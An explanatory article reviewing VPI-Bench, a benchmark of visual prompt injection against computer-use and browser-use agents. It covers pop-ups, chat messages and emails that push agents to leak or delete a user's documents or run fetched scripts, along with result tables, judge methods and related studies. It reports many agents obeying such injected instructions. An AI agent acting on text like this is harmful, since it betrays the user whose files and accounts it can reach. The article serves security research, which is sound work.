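# VPI-Bench: visual prompt injection attacks on computer-use and browser-use agents

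## What is a visual prompt injection, and what does VPI-Bench test?

VPI-Bench is a set of 306 test cases for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating software. Each test case gives an agent a harmless job on a website and displays a harmful instruction on a page that the agent will visit. The agent should do the job and ignore the instruction. On some platforms, computer-use agents carried out the harmful instruction in up to 51% of runs, and browser-use agents in up to 100%.

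Cao, Lim and colleagues (2026) introduced VPI-Bench in a paper of the same name. Nine of the ten authors work at the National University of Singapore, and the tenth, Nay Oo, works at Cyber Emerging Tech and R&D, a Singapore security group. They posted a first version online in June 2025 and a revised one in March 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, published the work in 2026. The two versions differ, so comparing figures requires knowing which version they come from. For example, the later version covers GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the first version appeared.

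### Computer-use agents and browser-use agents

A computer-use agent controls a whole computer. Its software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model returns an action, such as a click, a line of typing or a command for the operating system. The software performs the action and takes another screenshot, repeating the process until the model indicates that the task is finished. In VPI-Bench, these agents see web pages only as screenshots and run on a framework from Anthropic that lets the model change files, run commands and use local applications as well as browse the web.

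A browser-use agent acts only inside a web browser. The browser-use agents in VPI-Bench run on an open-source framework called Browser Use, and they receive a screenshot of each page along with the page's elements, meaning the buttons, links, fields and text that the browser has extracted from the page's code. They cannot access files on the machine itself, but people keep a lot of their data behind browser logins. VPI-Bench gives these agents a Google Drive account for a simulated user, and an agent can leak a document from it by opening the document in one tab and copying its contents into a form in another.

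An agent can use screenshots to read any program that has a window. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, point out that most desktop software has no page code to read. The text descriptions that operating systems keep for screen readers can partly substitute for it, but many applications support them poorly and they are slow to process. Developers have therefore been moving towards agents that work from screenshots alone.

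### Why text on a page can redirect a model

A word processor does not carry out orders in a letter opened with it, because the computer treats the program and the letter as different kinds of thing. A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream, and works out from the wording what to do next. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this design, in which applications put instructions and third-party data into a single natural-language context with no reliable way to keep them separate.

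Prompt injection exploits that missing boundary. An attacker plants text in material that an AI system will read, hoping the system will follow the attacker instead of its user. Security researchers often call this "indirect" prompt injection, and Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) contrasts it with the direct kind, in which a chatbot's user types the manipulative text. In VPI-Bench, the user is never the attacker. Planted text might at worst distort a chatbot's answer, but it can make an agent take actions with whatever access the user has granted.

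Most tasks require an agent to follow some of the instructions it reads on a page, so it can't ignore them all. When it fills in a form, it has to complete the fields marked as required. If a user tells it to handle their inbox and someone has emailed to request a reply by Friday, the user wants it to meet that deadline. The agent therefore has to judge which requests fall within what the user meant, and an attacker will try to make a hostile request look routine.

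A prompt injection is visual when it appears on the screen. Models that accept images convert a screenshot into numerical representations and process these together with the words of the prompt, so a sentence in a picture can influence the model much as a typed sentence would. Displayed text normally exists in the page's code too, so a browser-use agent may receive the same sentence both as an image and as text, while a computer-use agent receives it only as an image.

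Visual prompt injection uses plain words that anyone at the screen could read, so the attacker needs no special image processing. Some earlier attacks on image-reading models added noise to a picture, tuned to make the model misdescribe it. Zhang and colleagues note that such attacks take thousands of optimisation steps and transfer poorly to commercial models whose inner workings the attacker cannot inspect.

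### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. VPI-Bench's threat model has four parts: a user task, an imitation website, the displayed attack text and a prepared sandbox.

The user task is an everyday errand such as shopping or answering messages. The website is a working imitation of a familiar service, which the authors host so that agents can use it without affecting the real one. The site contains attack text with instructions for the injected task, a harmful task that is always independent of the user task. The sandbox is an isolated computer or an online account created for testing. The authors fill it with mock files and personal details that an agent could steal or destroy, and restore it between runs.

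Suppose someone asks a computer-use agent to find the cheapest kettle in an online shop, then leaves it to work unattended. The agent takes a screenshot of the shop, which includes a panel in a space where an advertiser could have placed it. The panel describes a supposedly required step for shoppers that involves a private document on the user's computer. If the attack fails, the agent ignores the panel or remarks that it looks suspicious, and continues comparing prices. If the attack works, the agent leaves the browser, finds the document, uploads it to a place the attacker controls, and then finishes the comparison. The user gets a correct answer about kettles and may not notice that anything else happened. A browser-use agent could similarly leak a document from the user's online storage.

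*VPI-Bench* assumes that the attacker knows neither who the user is nor which agent will encounter the attack. Its conference abstract calls such settings "black-box", because the attacker cannot look inside the system under attack. The attacker also has not broken into the website or the user's machine, and controls only ordinary content such as an advert, an email or a message. These requirements are modest, since anybody can send an email. The sandbox slightly favours the attacker, though, because it contains the files that the injected tasks call for. On a real machine, an attacker who knew nothing about the user would sometimes ask for a document that did not exist.

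Finally, VPI-Bench assumes that nobody watches the agent, and lists this among its limitations. The assumption matters more here than in a study of hidden text, because a user at the screen could read the attack and stop the agent. Zhang and colleagues defend the same choice in their own work, arguing that if an agent is meant to finish tasks with little or no supervision, it hardly matters whether a person would have spotted the trick. That seems right for tasks people leave the agent to do alone, but less persuasive when a user follows along and approves each step.

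### What earlier tests left out

Researchers had attacked web agents before 2025, but Cao and colleagues saw three gaps in that work. Most of the attacks hid text in a page's code, where an agent that works from screenshots would not see it. Many of the tests stopped after a single step, so they could show that an agent had been deceived but not what it did next. The attacks also caused harm only inside the browser, although computer-use agents can delete files and run programs.

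The closest predecessor to VPI-Bench is a pop-up study by Zhang, Yu and Yang, which first appeared in 2024 and was published at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They inserted pop-ups into two existing collections of agent tasks, OSWorld for desktop software and VisualWebArena for websites. They tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and measured how often an agent clicked on a pop-up, as a share of the steps at which one was on the screen.

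The agents clicked at 92.7% of such steps on OSWorld and at 73.1% on VisualWebArena. The overall average was 86%, closer to the OSWorld figure because two types of agent were tested there and only one on VisualWebArena. The agents clicked mainly because of the words in the pop-ups. When the pop-ups were blank, the rate fell below 4% in every setting.

Those figures, however, assume an attacker who knows the user's request, which an outsider would rarely know. The pop-up in the standard attack repeated that request. In a test of one model on each test bed, the pop-up instead used a guess at the request, based on what was on the screen. The click rate fell from 93% to 54% for screenshot-only agents on OSWorld, and from 62% to 8% for VisualWebArena agents, which also received text descriptions of the page.

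Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowing the user's request matters most and that other inside knowledge is relatively unnecessary. Their results only partly support this. Against screenshot-only agents, a generic alert that didn't mention the request succeeded 90% of the time, nearly as often as one that echoed it, but the same alert succeeded only 1% of the time on VisualWebArena. The success rate against screenshot-only agents also dropped to 11% when the attacker did not know where on the screen the pop-up would appear. Even without an attack, these agents completed only 6% to 22% of their OSWorld tasks.

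The study also measured only clicks. The test software discarded each click on a pop-up, so no page opened and no file moved. The 86% click rate therefore shows how readily these agents took a first wrong step, but not whether they would have gone on to find a private file, copy its contents into a form and submit the form. That takes several correct actions in a row and gives the model several chances to notice that something is wrong. VPI-Bench lets the run continue to that point, and the attacker does not control the user's request.

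*RedTeamCUA*, another ICLR 2026 benchmark, addresses the same gap. It combines a simulated operating system with simulated web platforms so that an attack can begin on a website and cause harm on the computer. VPI-Bench differs mainly in its focus on text that the agent sees on the screen.

### Injected text on live websites

Attackers have started using prompt injection outside the laboratory. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a security company's report covered by Mascellino (2026), documents two campaigns on live websites. One site posed as software documentation and steered coding agents towards paying three dollars for a fake licence key. The other impersonated a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker and contained text meant to make AI systems treat it as the real service.

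Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and tested it on the first site in a sandbox with 26 different models. Four models, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini, made the payment. On the second site, no model accepted the fake when the real service's page was available for comparison. Without that page, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another.

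None of this shows that a real user's agent has paid the attacker. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for, and Zscaler suggests the payments may date from earlier attacks.

The text in both campaigns also differed from the text in VPI-Bench because the attackers placed it outside the visible area of the page or in metadata meant for search engines. Software that reads the page's code would find it there, but a person or an agent that looks only at screenshots would not. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that criminals now write text for AI systems to read, but they are rather weak evidence about visual attacks.

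Surveys of the wider web show a similar pattern. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 87% were invisible to people, and only 236 were in plain view. Many were not criminal, including thousands from site owners trying to keep AI systems from reusing their content. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. In its own scan, Google also found mostly unsophisticated pranks and experiments, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

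Both surveys relied mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that omits most content behind a login. Neither would have counted injected instructions in inboxes or private messages, two of the places where VPI-Bench puts its attacks.

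## How were the 306 test cases built and scored?

Cao and colleagues chose a platform for each of five everyday uses of the internet: Amazon for shopping, Booking.com for travel, BBC News for news, Messenger for chat, and an email client. They rebuilt the platforms from screenshots or as replicas with the main functions, and listed harmful tasks for each. They then made a separate version of the page for every test case, with the attack text already in it.

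The attack text appears in a pop-up advert on the shopping, travel and news sites, in a chat message on Messenger, and in an email in the email client.

| Platform | User task | Delivery | Computer-use cases | Browser-use cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Buy an item at the lowest price | Pop-up | 60 | 19 | 79 |
| Booking.com | Book a cheap hotel | Pop-up | 60 | 19 | 79 |
| BBC News | Summarise the day's news | Pop-up | 60 | 19 | 79 |
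| Messenger | Reply to messages | Chat message | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| Email | Reply to emails, or summarise them | Email | 26 | 20 | 46 |
| Total | | | 219 | 87 | 306 |

Pop-ups account for 237 of the 306 cases, or 77%. The benchmark uses only six user tasks, because each platform has one except email, which has two. Most of the variety is in the injected tasks.

### The injected tasks

On each pop-up site, 42 of the 60 computer-use cases target a private document on the user's computer. The attacker wants the agent to upload the document or copy its contents into a form, and in 28 of these cases also to delete or alter the original. In the other 18 cases, the attacker wants the agent to fetch further instructions or a script and execute them on the computer. All 19 browser-use cases involve copying a document from Google Drive into a form, and 12 also involve a deletion or an edit. On Messenger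 and email, the attacker wants the agent to send out private information, delete files or messages, or run commands.

The three pop-up sites share the same injected tasks, with the same number of cases for each. Many cases differ only in a detail, such as the kind of document the attacker wants. By a count of the task table, the benchmark has 17 kinds of injected task, so its 306 page variants represent fewer than 306 distinct attacks.

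The authors also sort the cases by the attacker's goal. In the revised version, 24.5% of cases aim at an unauthorised action such as deleting a file, 20.6% at leaking private data, and 54.9% at both. In the first version, the shares were 39.2%, 35.3% and 25.5%. The task counts did not change between versions, so the authors relabelled existing cases. In the revised table, a message that contains private data counts as both a leak and an unauthorised action, since the user never asked the agent to send it. Results by goal therefore cover different groups of cases in the two versions.

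### Running a test

Each test record has five fields: an identifier, the address of the page, a list of commands that prepare the test environment, the user's request, and a description of the attacker's goal. The description of the attacker's goal is used for scoring, and the agent never receives it. The attack text is on the page rather than in the record.

The sandbox for computer-use agents is a Docker container, a software environment that behaves much like a separate machine and is easy to wipe and rebuild. Custom software prepares the container, sends the user's request and resets everything afterwards, so nobody has to supervise the runs. Four containers ran at once on an ordinary PC, while the language models ran on remote servers. The main benchmark took an estimated 94 hours of computing.

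Browser-use agents run directly on the PC. The simulated user has a real Google Drive account, and a script restores its contents between runs. The last steps of an attack are fairly realistic because the agent has to navigate the actual Google Drive interface, but a future replication depends on Google keeping that interface roughly the same.

All 306 pages are public. Depending on the case, the agent either gets the link in the user's request or starts with the page already open.

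### Attempted rate and success rate

VPI-Bench has two main measures. If N is the number of runs, then:

Attempted rate = N(attempted) / N

Success rate = N(successful) / N

A run counts as attempted if the agent took any action towards the injected task. It counts as successful only if the agent completed every necessary step. Both rates are fractions of all runs, so the success rate cannot exceed the attempted rate. The authors ran each case three times and averaged the results.

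For example, testing a browser-use agent on ten Messenger cases three times each gives 30 runs. If the agent takes a step towards the injected task in 18 runs and completes it in 12, the attempted rate is 18/30, or 60%, and the success rate is 12/30, or 40%. In the other six attempts, 20% of all runs, the agent started the task but did not finish it. The agent therefore completed two-thirds of the attacks it began, which is the success rate divided by the attempted rate.

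A single run affects the rate more in the smaller categories. One run out of 30 changes a Messenger rate by 3.3 percentage points, while one run out of 180 changes a computer-use agent's Amazon rate by 0.6. Three runs of the same case also provide less information than one run each of three different cases would.

The success rate can understate harm because it requires the agent to complete every step. If the attacker wants a document uploaded and then deleted, and the agent uploads it but doesn't delete the original, VPI-Bench records an attempt but not a success, even though the attacker now has the document.

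An agent can often leak private data without completing the injected task. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, re-ran the 57 browser-use pop-up cases three times each with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The agent attempted the injected task in 98.8% of the 171 runs but completed it in only 35.1%. It completed 59 of the 63 runs in which the attacker wanted only a document's contents, but only 1 of the 108 in which the attacker also wanted the document deleted or edited. It still submitted the form in at least 106 of those 108 runs. If the forms carried the contents the attacker wanted, private data left the account in about 96% of all runs, nearly three times the completion rate. For cases with several steps, the attempted rate may therefore be a better measure of danger, although it also counts first steps that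 would have led to no harm.

Success rates are also hard to compare across benchmarks because they score repeated runs differently. In its main results, *RedTeamCUA* counts an attack as successful if it works in at least one of three runs. An attack that works in one of three runs scores 100% by that rule and 33% in VPI-Bench.

### The LLM judges

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judge whether the agent attempted the injected task and whether it succeeded. Each judge receives the user task, the injected task and the log of the agent's actions. It is instructed to break the injected task into steps, look for matching behaviour in the log, and answer yes or no to each question with a reason. The majority answer to each question is final.

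To check the judges, the authors labelled 100 randomly chosen logs by hand. The judges' majority vote matched the human label on 98 logs for attempts and 95 for completion. GPT-4o was the most accurate individual judge, with 97 and 95 matches, and Claude was the least accurate, with 91 and 93.

These are good results, but 100 logs is a small sample. With agreement on 95 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, so a gap of a few points between two agents' success rates is weak evidence of a real difference. Accuracy also doesn't show which way the judge erred. If agents had attempted the injected task in 90 of the 100 logs, a judge that always answered yes would have scored 90%. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which also tests computer-use agents, handles this better. It compares its judge with human experts on all 250 of the judged tasks for two agent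 systems. It reports agreement, along with how many of the judge's alarms were correct, how many unsafe runs the judge caught, and how far the agreement exceeded chance.

All three judges are also among the models tested, so in some runs a model votes on its own behaviour. Evidence on whether models judge their own family more leniently is mixed. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer complaints, found that every judge favoured its own model family most. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark whose judges are also among the models it tests, found no strong pattern of this kind. Both studies asked judges to assess the quality or acceptability of replies, which leaves more room for bias than judging whether an agent uploaded a file. Voting also gives some protection, since a lenient judge cannot clear an agent unless another judge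 agrees. The bias is probably small in VPI-Bench, which could have tested for it by recounting the votes without the agent's own model.

A more basic weakness is that the judges read only the log, and an agent might report deleting a file when the command had failed. *RedTeamCUA* judges success by the outcome of the run, for example whether the file is gone. VPI-Bench could do much the same, because its authors know exactly which files they put in the sandbox. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also use fixed rules instead of judges in their own benchmark.

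For the computer-use agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone sorts the runs a second time. It divides unfinished attempts into those that completed part of the injected task and those that completed none of it. It divides runs without an attempt by whether the agent recognised the attack, counting any sign of suspicion in the log as recognition. VPI-Bench reports no hand check of this step, so the recognition figures are less well supported than the two main rates.

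### Limits of the design

VPI-Bench isolates the effect of vision for computer-use agents but not for browser-use agents. A browser-use agent that obeys a pop-up may be responding to the image, the text from the page's code, or both.

One of the browser-use agents probably saw no images. It runs on DeepSeek-V3, which does not natively accept images, according to *BusMA* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating agents. The Browser Use documentation page *llm providers* states that the software turns screenshots off for DeepSeek models. For that agent, VPI-Bench would then be an ordinary test of text injection. A cleaner test would show browser-use agents the attack text only in the screenshot, as Zhang, Zhong and colleagues do with their own pages.

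They also point out that the attack text in VPI-Bench states its harmful aim openly, whereas a real attacker could show an innocuous notice and hide the harmful destination behind a button. An agent that obeys the open text had the information it needed to refuse, so its failure can't be blamed on the subtlety of the trick. But an agent that refuses an open request might still fall for a disguised one, so a low score on VPI-Bench is weak evidence of safety.

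Platforms are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. If an agent follows injected instructions more often on Messenger than on BBC News, the cause could be the chat format, the user task or the different mix of injected tasks. Only the two Email user tasks can be compared directly, because they come with the same number and kinds of injected task. Computer-use and browser-use agents are also hard to compare, because they face different cases on different software and mostly use different models.

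*VPI-Bench* also does not report whether agents finished the user's task. Other researchers measure this as "utility under attack", which *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) defines as the share of tasks in which the agent does what the user wanted despite the injection. Without that figure, an agent that got stuck before it reached the hostile email looks as safe as one that read the email and carried on with the task. The paper also does not show how often a hijacked agent goes back and completes the user's task, which would make the attack harder for the user to notice.

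The first version of the VPI-Bench paper lists four limitations. The benchmark covers only five platforms. Advertising companies might filter out hostile pop-ups before anyone sees them. The test pages are simpler than real ones, and more complicated pages might make both the user's task and the injected task harder for the agent. A user watching the agent could also step in.

The revised version keeps only the point about supervision, but the other three still apply because the platforms and task counts have not changed. The filtering problem matters most, since it affects 77% of the cases. If advertising networks reliably blocked such pop-ups, the attack tested on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News would seldom reach an agent through an advert. The Messenger and email cases do not depend on an advertiser's checks, but there are only 69 of them.

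## Which agents followed the injected instructions, and how often?

Every agent in the main tests followed injected instructions at least some of the time. When the attack came in a pop-up, the browser-use agents almost always started the injected task and usually finished it. The two computer-use agents resisted pop-ups more often, but they started the injected task in nearly half the runs with a hostile chat message or email.

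The first version of *VPI-Bench* covers the seven agents in this table. Each cell gives the attempted rate and then the success rate, in percent. The paper does not report the last column, which weights each platform by its number of cases.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Computer-use* | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0 | 53.8 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 | 15 / 13 |
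| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 | 43 / 30 |
| *Browser-use* | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.1 / 15.4 | 41.7 / 36.7 | 78 / 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 | 82 / 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 | 87 / 77 |
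| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 / 73.7 | 98.2 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 | 84 / 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 / 78.9 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 | 88 / 69 |

The revised version adds GPT-5 as a browser-use agent and finds it no safer than the older GPT-4o. But in *GhostEI-Bench* (2025), which tests agents that operate phones, GPT-5 had the lowest vulnerability rate of any model, at 16.4%, and completed the most user tasks. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another.

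All eight agents ran on models that were current in 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, notes that Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 3.5, so outside researchers can no longer repeat that part of the experiment.

### The headline figures

*VPI-Bench* reports a maximum attack success rate of 51% for computer-use agents, which comes from Sonnet 3.5 completing the injected task in 20 of 39 runs on Messenger. Those runs cover only 13 cases, so the true rate for attacks of this kind could easily be 35% or 65%. It is also an odd figure to represent computer-use agents in general, because Sonnet 3.5 was the more resistant of the two computer-use agents and completed only 13% of the attacks overall. If an agent counts as deceived once it starts the injected task, the highest computer-use figure is 59.4%,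 for Sonnet 3.7 on Booking.com.

The highest success rate for a browser-use agent was 100%, by Sonnet 3.7 on Amazon, where it completed the injected task in all 57 runs, covering 19 cases. No other agent reached a 100% success rate on any platform. The other 100% figures in the table are attempted rates, each also based on 19 cases.

The paper's text sometimes overstates these results. It says browser-use agents frequently reach 100% success, but this happened only once. The revised version also claims all browser-use models exceed 50% on Messenger and email, but Sonnet 3.7 is below 50% on both platforms by either measure. On email, no browser-use agent in the table completed more than half of the attacks.

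Sonnet 3.7's browser-use result on Messenger has another problem. The browser-use set has ten Messenger cases, each run three times, but no whole number of runs out of 30 gives 23.1% or 15.4%. Those rates match 9 and 6 runs out of 39, the total for the computer-use set. The authors may have tested this agent on the wrong cases or divided by the wrong total. Either way, the unusually low figure is less trustworthy than the rest of the table.

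### Pop-ups compared with messages and emails

Overall, Sonnet 3.7 attempted the injected task almost three times as often as Sonnet 3.5 when both worked as computer-use agents. Nearly all of that difference comes from the three pop-up sites, where Sonnet 3.7 attempted the task in 42% of runs and Sonnet 3.5 in 8%. Sonnet 3.5 was no safer on Messenger and email, where it attempted the task in 49% of runs, compared with 45% for Sonnet 3.7.

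This is hard to see in the overall rates because pop-ups make up 180 of the 219 computer-use cases. If all five platforms counted equally, the attack success rate would rise from 13% to 23% for Sonnet 3.5, but only from 30% to 34% for Sonnet 3.7. For an agent that will handle an inbox, the email column is more relevant than the overall rate.

Sonnet 3.7 also completed more of the attacks it began on Messenger and email (89%) than on the pop-up sites (67%). An agent answering messages already has the tool it needs to send someone private information, whereas many of the pop-up attacks also require it to upload a document and then delete or alter the original.

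*RedTeamCUA* found a similar weakness in chat. It tested the same harmful goals in a forum, a file-sharing service and a chat application, and attacks succeeded most often in the chat application. The paper suggests that agents may trust direct messages more than public comments, and that sending data seems natural in a chat. Because the goals were the same on each platform, these results are better evidence than VPI-Bench's that the platform itself affects how often attacks succeed.

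The browser-use agents had the opposite pattern, which a general tendency to trust messages can't explain. The five in the table attempted the injected task in 99% of pop-up runs and completed it in 84%, compared with 50% and 39% of email runs.

Sonnet 3.7, which was tested in both groups, attempted the injected task in every pop-up test case as a browser-use agent but in fewer than half as a computer-use agent. Anthropic's protections for computer use might account for some of the gap, although the software and the test cases also differed. On email, the attempted rates were close, at 38.5% for the computer-use agent and 41.7% for the browser-use agent.

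### When the attack resembles the user's task

The revised version of *VPI-Bench* reports separate results for two email tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a browser-use agent. The agent attempted the injected task in 96.67% of runs (29 of 30) when the user wanted replies, but in only 16.67% (5 of 30) when the user wanted a summary. Each task had ten cases, and each case was run three times.

This is probably the most informative comparison in the benchmark, because both groups face the same kinds of injected tasks. Replying to emails usually involves acting on what they ask for, so a hostile request looks like one more item to deal with, whereas an agent writing a summary can mention the request without acting on it. The result covers one model and few cases, but the gap is far too large to be due to sampling error.

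It also means that Gemini's average of 56.7% on email describes neither job well. Someone who uses an agent like this only for summaries faces much less risk than someone who lets it reply, but Gemini still took a step towards the injected task in five runs where the user had asked only for a summary.

The user's task on BBC News is also to summarise, and the computer-use agents were most resistant there. Sonnet 3.7 attempted 19.4% of the attacks on BBC News, 47.8% on Amazon and 59.4% on Booking.com, although all three sites share the same injected tasks. VPI-Bench notes that a news summary requires no access to the user's information or computer, and suggests that the agent might also trust a pop-up less on the BBC site because it seems out of place there.

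But the browser-use agents attempted between 94.7% and 100% of the BBC attacks, so neither explanation applies to them. A mismatch between the attack and the user's task seems to reduce attempts only among agents that already have some tendency to resist.

How the user words the request may matter too. In *RedTeamCUA*, attacks succeeded less often when the user gave specific instructions or left the agent fewer decisions to make. An agent with a vague request has to work out the missing steps from what it reads, and the attacker may have written some of it.

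### Recognition and timing

An agent can fail to carry out an injected task without noticing the attack, so *VPI-Bench* examines what the two computer-use agents did in each run. On Booking.com, Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack and declined to act in 64.4% of runs, while Sonnet 3.7 did so in only 16.7%. Sonnet 3.7 completed the injected task in 36.7% of runs, started but did not finish it in about 23%, and neither attempted it nor showed suspicion in the remaining 24% or so. Across the platforms, Sonnet 3.7's runs were spread more widely than Sonnet 3.5's over success, partial execution and failed execution.

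Each agent recognized the injected request as hostile in fewer than 16% of email runs. Sonnet 3.5 made no attempt to follow the request in 54% of email runs and Sonnet 3.7 made none in 62%, so in most of the runs without an attempt, the agent either overlooked the request or misunderstood it. This safety is fragile because a clearer or more prominent request might have worked.

The first version of the paper concludes that most agents fail to explicitly recognise attacks. The evidence is too limited to support this, because the analysis covers only two agents, and one of them recognised about two-thirds of the attacks on Booking.com and BBC News. A narrower claim about email would be better supported.

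VPI-Bench also tests whether it matters when the agent first sees the attack. In the early condition, the hostile message was visible in the first screenshot, for example as the first email in the inbox. In the late condition, it appeared only in a later screenshot. Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late attacks and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones, but attack success rates stayed high in both conditions. Messenger and email have only 39 computer-use cases between them, so this difference between the models may be noise. It is safer to conclude that an agent doesn't become reliably more resistant as it gets further into a task.

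### When weak agents look safe

*VPI-Bench* also includes a small experiment with UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces. UI-TARS attempted the injected task in 78.95% of runs on Amazon and 70% on Messenger, but never completed it on either platform.

UI-TARS's success rate of zero reflects incompetence. It often misclicked or described buttons that did not exist, and when the user mentioned being busy, it sometimes treated the remark as being about itself. In one run, it read a message asking for financial details and planned to look for them in its notes, but it kept opening messages instead and completed neither the attacker's task nor the user's. Judged by success rate alone, UI-TARS would be the safest model in the paper, even though it set out to follow the injected instructions in most of the attacks.

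In *RedTeamCUA*'s main test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a computer-use agent attempted 64.4% of the attacks and completed 42.9%, compared with about 43% and 30% in VPI-Bench. The higher figures don't show that RedTeamCUA's attacks are stronger, because it counts an attack as successful if it works in any of three runs, and the test places the agent directly on the page with the hostile text.

Attacks on OpenAI's Operator succeeded only 7.6% of the time in the same test. Operator asks the user to confirm important actions and pauses when it detects a possible injection, and the scoring assumes that the user then stops the attack. When the researchers simulated a user who approved everything, the attack success rate rose to 30.9%, so most of Operator's advantage depended on an attentive user.

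The researchers also ran 50 of their most dangerous tasks from the beginning, so that each agent had to find the hostile page on its own. Sonnet 3.7 carried out the attack in 50% of these tasks and failed to reach the page in another 15 of the 50. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attack in 60%. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 83%, because it rarely got lost or failed to finish what it started.

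With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell back to 50%. The model was at least as capable as Opus 4.5, but it identified the attack in 25 of the 50 tasks, compared with only three for Opus 4.5. It still obeyed every attack it did not recognise, but none of its resistance in this test came from getting stuck, which makes its 50% more encouraging than the same figure for Sonnet 3.7.

### Newer agents

The only published rerun of VPI-Bench on frontier models from 2026 appears to be a small one by Saban, who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the original pages. Each model took a step towards the attacker's goal in 3 of its 25 runs (12%). Across both models, this happened in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and 5 of 20 with chat messages or emails.

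The pop-up result is a large change from 2025, when browser-use agents tried to carry out the injected instructions in nearly every such attack. Even with only 30 runs, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 17%. The rate for messages and emails is much less certain, plausibly anywhere from 9% to 49%, but it suggests that the weakness of older computer-use agents in these settings persists.

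Saban's figures are not directly comparable with the original ones. The agents in Saban's tests had only a browser, so they could not damage files on a computer. They also had no logged-in Google account, so most of the attacks they began ended at a login page. Saban's software checked only whether an agent opened an outside site, typed planted credentials or submitted the attacker's form, so it could have missed other harmful steps, such as deleting a message.

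There seem to be no VPI-Bench results for the newest models, including the pair Anthropic released in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Other tests give some idea of how recent agents behave, but they use different attacks and ways of counting.

Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 vary widely between tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition to hijack AI agents. Computer-use attacks succeeded in 1.1% of conversations with Opus 4.5, compared with 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its own browser tests, Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The rate was 83% in RedTeamCUA's test of dangerous tasks.

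These results are consistent with one another. The competition's rate divides successes by all conversations, including those in which contestants were still experimenting. RedTeamCUA selected tasks on which attacks had already worked well against other agents, and its hostile text is meant to fit the user's request. The competition's low rate per conversation is also only partly reassuring, because across all types of agent, contestants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 for 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours they were trying to produce.

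Anthropic's figures suggest that browser use improved sooner than computer use. According to Saban, attacks in Anthropic's browser tests succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. But in computer use, single attempts against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 12% to 14% of the time, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results.

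Opus 4.6 did no better in that setting. VentureBeat reports that when the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, which is the more relevant figure if an attacker can send many emails.

Later models appear much more resistant to prompt injection. In the third-party summary, the single-attempt attack success rate in computer use is about 0.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, roughly a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that no attacks on the more recent Claude Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 more in prompt-injection resistance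 than in any other area of agent safety, with gains in both computer and browser use.

A low success rate for fixed attacks can be misleading, though. In *SIR*, Xiong, He and colleagues report that fixed, hand-written attacks against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on none of 50 RedTeamCUA tasks, while attacks revised in response to the model's refusals succeeded on 28% of the same tasks.

A model that resists attacks in a browser may not resist them in other work. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 of the multi-step browser attacks that Saban counted in the main results. When the same models worked as coding agents and loaded hostile instruction files, the most effective attack on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 40 runs, and the most effective attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100.

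## Which defences stop these attacks?

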